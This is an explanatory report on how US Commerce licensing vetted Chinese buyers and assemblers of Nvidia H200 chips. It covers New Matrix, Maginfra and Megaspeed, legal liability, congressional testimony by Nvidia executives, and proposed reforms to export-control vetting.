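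Blacklisting New Matrix would require more evidence, though perhaps not proof that chips had been diverted. The risk of future diversion was enough for BIS to put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November, according to the filing quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). An empty office and two owners with ties to Wise Road might meet that standard, but a new company with new owners on paper could replace New Matrix in weeks. Listing a company also doesn't necessarily cancel a license it already has, so BIS would need to deal with the license too.

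### Has BIS acted against New Matrix or Maginfra?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commerce Department had added the two Chinese companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, to its trade blacklist. The November 23 listing of Megaspeed, also reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026), covered six other entities, all in Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia. Neither Chinese company was among them.

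License information is confidential and BIS doesn't normally announce a suspension, so it may have removed both companies from their licenses without telling anyone except the exporter.

Nvidia can also refuse to sell to a company even when a license allows the sale. It has blocked sales to Megaspeed, its subsidiary Speedmatrix and, since November, other companies associated with the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. Nobody has reported a similar block on New Matrix or Maginfra.

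### Who can be held liable

#### The exporter

The exporter is the easiest party to punish because it is within reach of American courts. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an illegal shipment of 1,000 H200s at an assumed $20,000 each, the maximum would be $40 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Criminal penalties require a willful violation and go up to $1 million per violation, plus up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

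If the application described a workshop at New Matrix's listed address and the exporter knew there wasn't one, the exporter could face prosecution. If the exporter had believed what New Matrix told it, BIS could still consider a civil fine, but would probably be more lenient if the exporter had tried to check. If the application instead gave the address of a real workshop somewhere else, the empty office wouldn't make the application false.

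The regulations also treat an exporter's statements as continuing in effect, so anyone who made one must notify BIS on learning that a material fact has changed. After the Times article came out, a careful exporter would have compared it with the application. If the two didn't match, the exporter needed to tell BIS, and shipping more chips without doing so could be a knowing violation.

The closest precedent is Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in total over sales to Central South CAD Center, an alias for a blacklisted Chinese military university. The sales had begun ten years earlier, in 2015. A Cadence sales manager had told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Prosecutors had emails showing what Cadence's staff knew, but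 no similar evidence has become public about Nvidia and New Matrix.

#### The buyer

A foreign company that breaks a license condition also violates US law. The license holder has to send the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to, so an assembler can't easily claim it didn't know about them. But the US would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets or arresting its managers in Beijing, so the realistic punishment is to cut the company off from American goods.

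That works well against a company that needs those goods. In 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a telecom equipment maker since cleared to buy H200s, for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and paid $1 billion to get the ban lifted. A shell company with no staff and no other business would lose almost nothing, and its owners could abandon it. Because the threat of punishment is weakest against the kind of company BIS most needs to deter, there is good reason to check such companies before the chips leave.

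#### The officials

An official who approved New Matrix in good faith would generally face no personal liability, even if the decision was poor. Taking a bribe or knowingly lying to Congress would be a crime, but nobody has presented evidence of either. Without some protection, licensing officers would have a strong incentive to refuse unfamiliar applications.

Officials answer to their superiors, the Commerce Department's inspector general and Congress. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays The Information's report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sometimes pushed staff to approve H200 exports over other agencies' objections. Overruling another department isn't illegal in itself, since the review process has a procedure for it. But if a department had objected to New Matrix, its objection would be strong evidence that the government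 had known about the problem. No report connects any objection to New Matrix or Maginfra.

### What the penalty figures measure

BIS responded to the Times in part by citing $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026. The new officers matter because the agency's resources are spread thin, but neither figure measures how carefully BIS vets buyers.

Annual penalty totals depend on a few large cases, usually about old sales. BIS's share of the Cadence settlement was about $95 million, or 29 percent of the 2025 total. In 2023, a settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate came to $300 million.

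Careless licensing also tends to produce no penalties. If BIS clears a front company by mistake, it can't fine an exporter that told the truth as it knew it and shipped what the license allowed. The penalty total would be the same whether BIS had investigated New Matrix for a month or not at all.

The new officers are enforcement staff, who mainly investigate violations. Licensing officers handle the applications, and their numbers had shrunk. BIS has not published how many of the foreign companies on H200 applications it had visited, how many it had removed before approving a license, or how many its own analysts had rated as risky. Those numbers would be more informative.

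### The congressional inquiry

The House committees' interest in Nvidia began with a different customer, Megaspeed. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, whom some US officials accuse of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

The New Matrix article then gave Congress a second reason to ask how Nvidia and Commerce check customers. In a November 11 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on chip exports to China. The next day Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, opened an investigation into the H200 approvals. Their letter,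 from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), describes "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses and "a profound lack of due diligence" at Commerce.

Wyden and Neal's term "cutout" means much the same as "front," so they went beyond what the Times had established. Their investigation also covers the government's 25 percent share, which they call an unconstitutional export tax.

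The Republican chairmen of three House committees wrote the same day to ask Jensen Huang, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter, and Kessler to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang gave a closed-door interview on December 1 and Teter on December 2. The committees released Teter's transcript on December 7. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia, as a witness and not as a target.

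#### What Huang said

Huang told the committees that he couldn't recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. He said repeatedly that Teter was responsible for checking customers. These details come from *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, which had been critical of Huang.

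He also said that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and didn't deny that it happened. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The committee considers this a reversal, and it looks like one. He also said he wasn't aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, which makes his earlier assurances about the military less useful as evidence. Those assurances may have been correct, but they apparently weren't based on anything that people at Nvidia had looked into and told him.

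#### What Teter said about Megaspeed

Teter testified that Nvidia's 2023 review of Megaspeed "did not find any red flags", according to *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue at the time nor its ownership structure raised concerns.

Under BIS's guidance, a buyer's lack of business background is a red flag. New companies do open data centers, and Nvidia may have had good reasons to accept Megaspeed, but it should at least have recorded the red flag and its reasons for setting it aside. Teter's answer is the best available clue to how Nvidia would have treated New Matrix, which was similarly new. If Nvidia saw nothing to explain at Megaspeed, it may not have asked New Matrix many questions either.

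Nvidia began checking on delivered chips only in 2025, shortly before the Times's first report on Megaspeed that October, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press story. When Nvidia couldn't get into a site in Malaysia, Teter put Megaspeed on a no-sell list. He couldn't remember how many servers Nvidia had failed to account for.

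Nvidia didn't tell the US government about the block. It may not have told the server makers that distribute its chips in Southeast Asia either, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). If so, a server maker could have kept selling Nvidia chips to a customer Nvidia no longer trusted. BIS could prevent this by requiring exporters of AI chips to report any customer they drop over a compliance concern.

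When asked where the chips were, Teter compared them to laptops and to Toyota trucks that end up with the militant group ISIS. The comparison is fair for a chip sold through several resellers, but weaker for a licensed H200, because the government has made that sale depend on who ends up with the chip.

#### What Teter said about New Matrix and Maginfra

According to the committee's summary, Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as "facilitators" for H200 sales. This is probably the most useful new fact about the case since the Times article.

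It makes an innocent explanation somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that real customers wanted these two companies to do the work. It also suggests that Nvidia didn't pick them for their ability to build servers. The summary doesn't identify the customers. If one was, say, a large internet company, BIS could ask it for the assembly contract and ask why it chose a one-year-old company unknown to the property managers at that company's own address. A customer with its own license to protect would have a strong incentive to answer.

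When committee members asked about reports that the two companies might be smuggling fronts, Teter reportedly questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. There is an argument for that view, since Beijing can probably get chips from any company in China if it wants them badly enough, so it may matter little which company buys them. But the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for transfers inside China, and Nvidia had praised the policy for limiting sales to approved customers. If diversion within China doesn't matter, there is little point in approving customers. Teter's view is worrying because Teter is the executive in charge of Nvidia's export compliance.

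Teter also described how Nvidia helped negotiate the license conditions. In early 2026 Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and gathered their edits. At Kessler's request, he presented their position on a call with several US agencies.

The committee says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes a little further than this account does, because the summary doesn't establish that the government accepted any of the edits. Regulators often consult the companies that will have to follow a rule, and a data-center operator may well know that a proposed inspection schedule won't work. But here the buyers wanted looser terms, and the seller, which wanted the sale, spoke for them as well as for itself. An official who wanted to know what terms the buyers could accept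 should have asked them directly and also consulted independent experts.

#### What is disputed

Huang and Teter contradict each other on when Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. Huang said he found out "quite a bit later", but Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it (Inquisitr, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said Teter "absolutely" contradicted him (Paoletto, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia said Teter's testimony built on Huang's. Huang or Teter may have misremembered, and a dated email would probably show when Huang was told.

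News accounts also differ on who kept Nvidia out of the Malaysian site. Reuters says Megaspeed refused access, while the Associated Press says Malaysia's government did. A refusal by Megaspeed would make the company look much guiltier than a refusal by the government would.

The most serious dispute is about Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed. Both Democratic letters cite Times reporting that the department halted or changed the investigation after Nvidia contacted officials. In Teter's milder account, he raised the matter with Kessler, who directed him to enforcement officials, and they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. That would be a proper answer, but it doesn't explain what happened to the investigation afterward. Neither account concerns New Matrix's license.

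Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Nobody has yet reported any sworn testimony about why BIS cleared New Matrix, and Kessler is the official best placed to give it.

### Proposals to change the vetting

Any bill that hasn't become law by January 3, 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Besides the Chip Security Act, which would mainly help after delivery, several proposals would affect how the government checks buyers.

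| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Step it would strengthen | Would it have changed this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House committee approved it in January 2026 | Government review | Possibly, if Congress had seen the assemblers' names |
| More BIS officers abroad | BIS has requested 40 for fiscal year 2027 | Site visits | Only if a reviewer had asked for a visit |
| Better BIS software | Needs money but no new law | Ownership search | Quite likely, if someone had followed up the alert |
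| Rewards for whistleblowers | Senators introduced a bill in April 2025 | Detecting diversion | Probably not before approval |
| Taking export controls away from Lutnick | An idea that lawmakers have raised | Government review | Depends on who took over |

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's bill would require the government to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. Congress would have 30 days to block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, and in April it advanced several other export-control bills. None of these bills appears to have become law.

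Congress has long had a similar power to block arms sales by resolution, but it has never stopped one this way. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump announced the H200 policy himself, so he would presumably have vetoed a resolution against it.

The notice might have been more useful than the vote. With 30 days and a list of names, committee staff could have looked up New Matrix in the Chinese company register, and BIS might have dropped the company out of embarrassment. But New Matrix would not have appeared in a notice that named only the buyers. Opponents object that the bill would take authority from the president and turn each license into a political fight. That concern is reasonable for a small sale to a well-known company, but less convincing for sales worth billions of dollars, which are already political.

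#### Staff and software

More officers abroad would let BIS visit more companies, at least where the host government agreed. The extra officers would help with a company like New Matrix only if BIS also decided to visit every unfamiliar assembler.

Software looks like better value. A program could compare each foreign company on an application with Chinese registration records, patents and the Entity List, and alert a reviewer if the company was less than three years old or shared people with a company on the list. It would have flagged New Matrix immediately because of its age, and might have flagged Maginfra because of its patents. It would also produce false matches, especially among common Chinese names, so BIS would need people who read Chinese and have time to sort through the alerts, or they would go unread.

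#### Whistleblowers

A bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. An engineer who had visited New Matrix, or a clerk who had handled its paperwork, might know more about it than any database. But they would get money only if there was a violation and someone paid a fine, and anyone living in China would take a serious risk by helping the US government. The bill would probably work better against smuggling through American companies than against a shell company in Beijing.

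#### Changing who is in charge

Some lawmakers have suggested stripping Lutnick of his authority over export controls, withholding money from his department or removing him, according to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him.

Moving the authority to the Pentagon would separate licensing from a department whose job includes promoting American exports. But the Pentagon would probably refuse many harmless sales, and allied countries might stop cooperating with controls they thought were too broad. If the pressure to approve H200s came from the White House, moving the authority would not remove it.

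Withholding money from Commerce might force it to answer Congress's questions, but could easily make the vetting worse. BIS is part of Commerce, and a general cut could keep it from hiring the analysts and officers that other lawmakers want. If Congress wants to use the budget to get answers, it could instead hold back money for the secretary's own office until BIS explains in writing how it checked each assembler.
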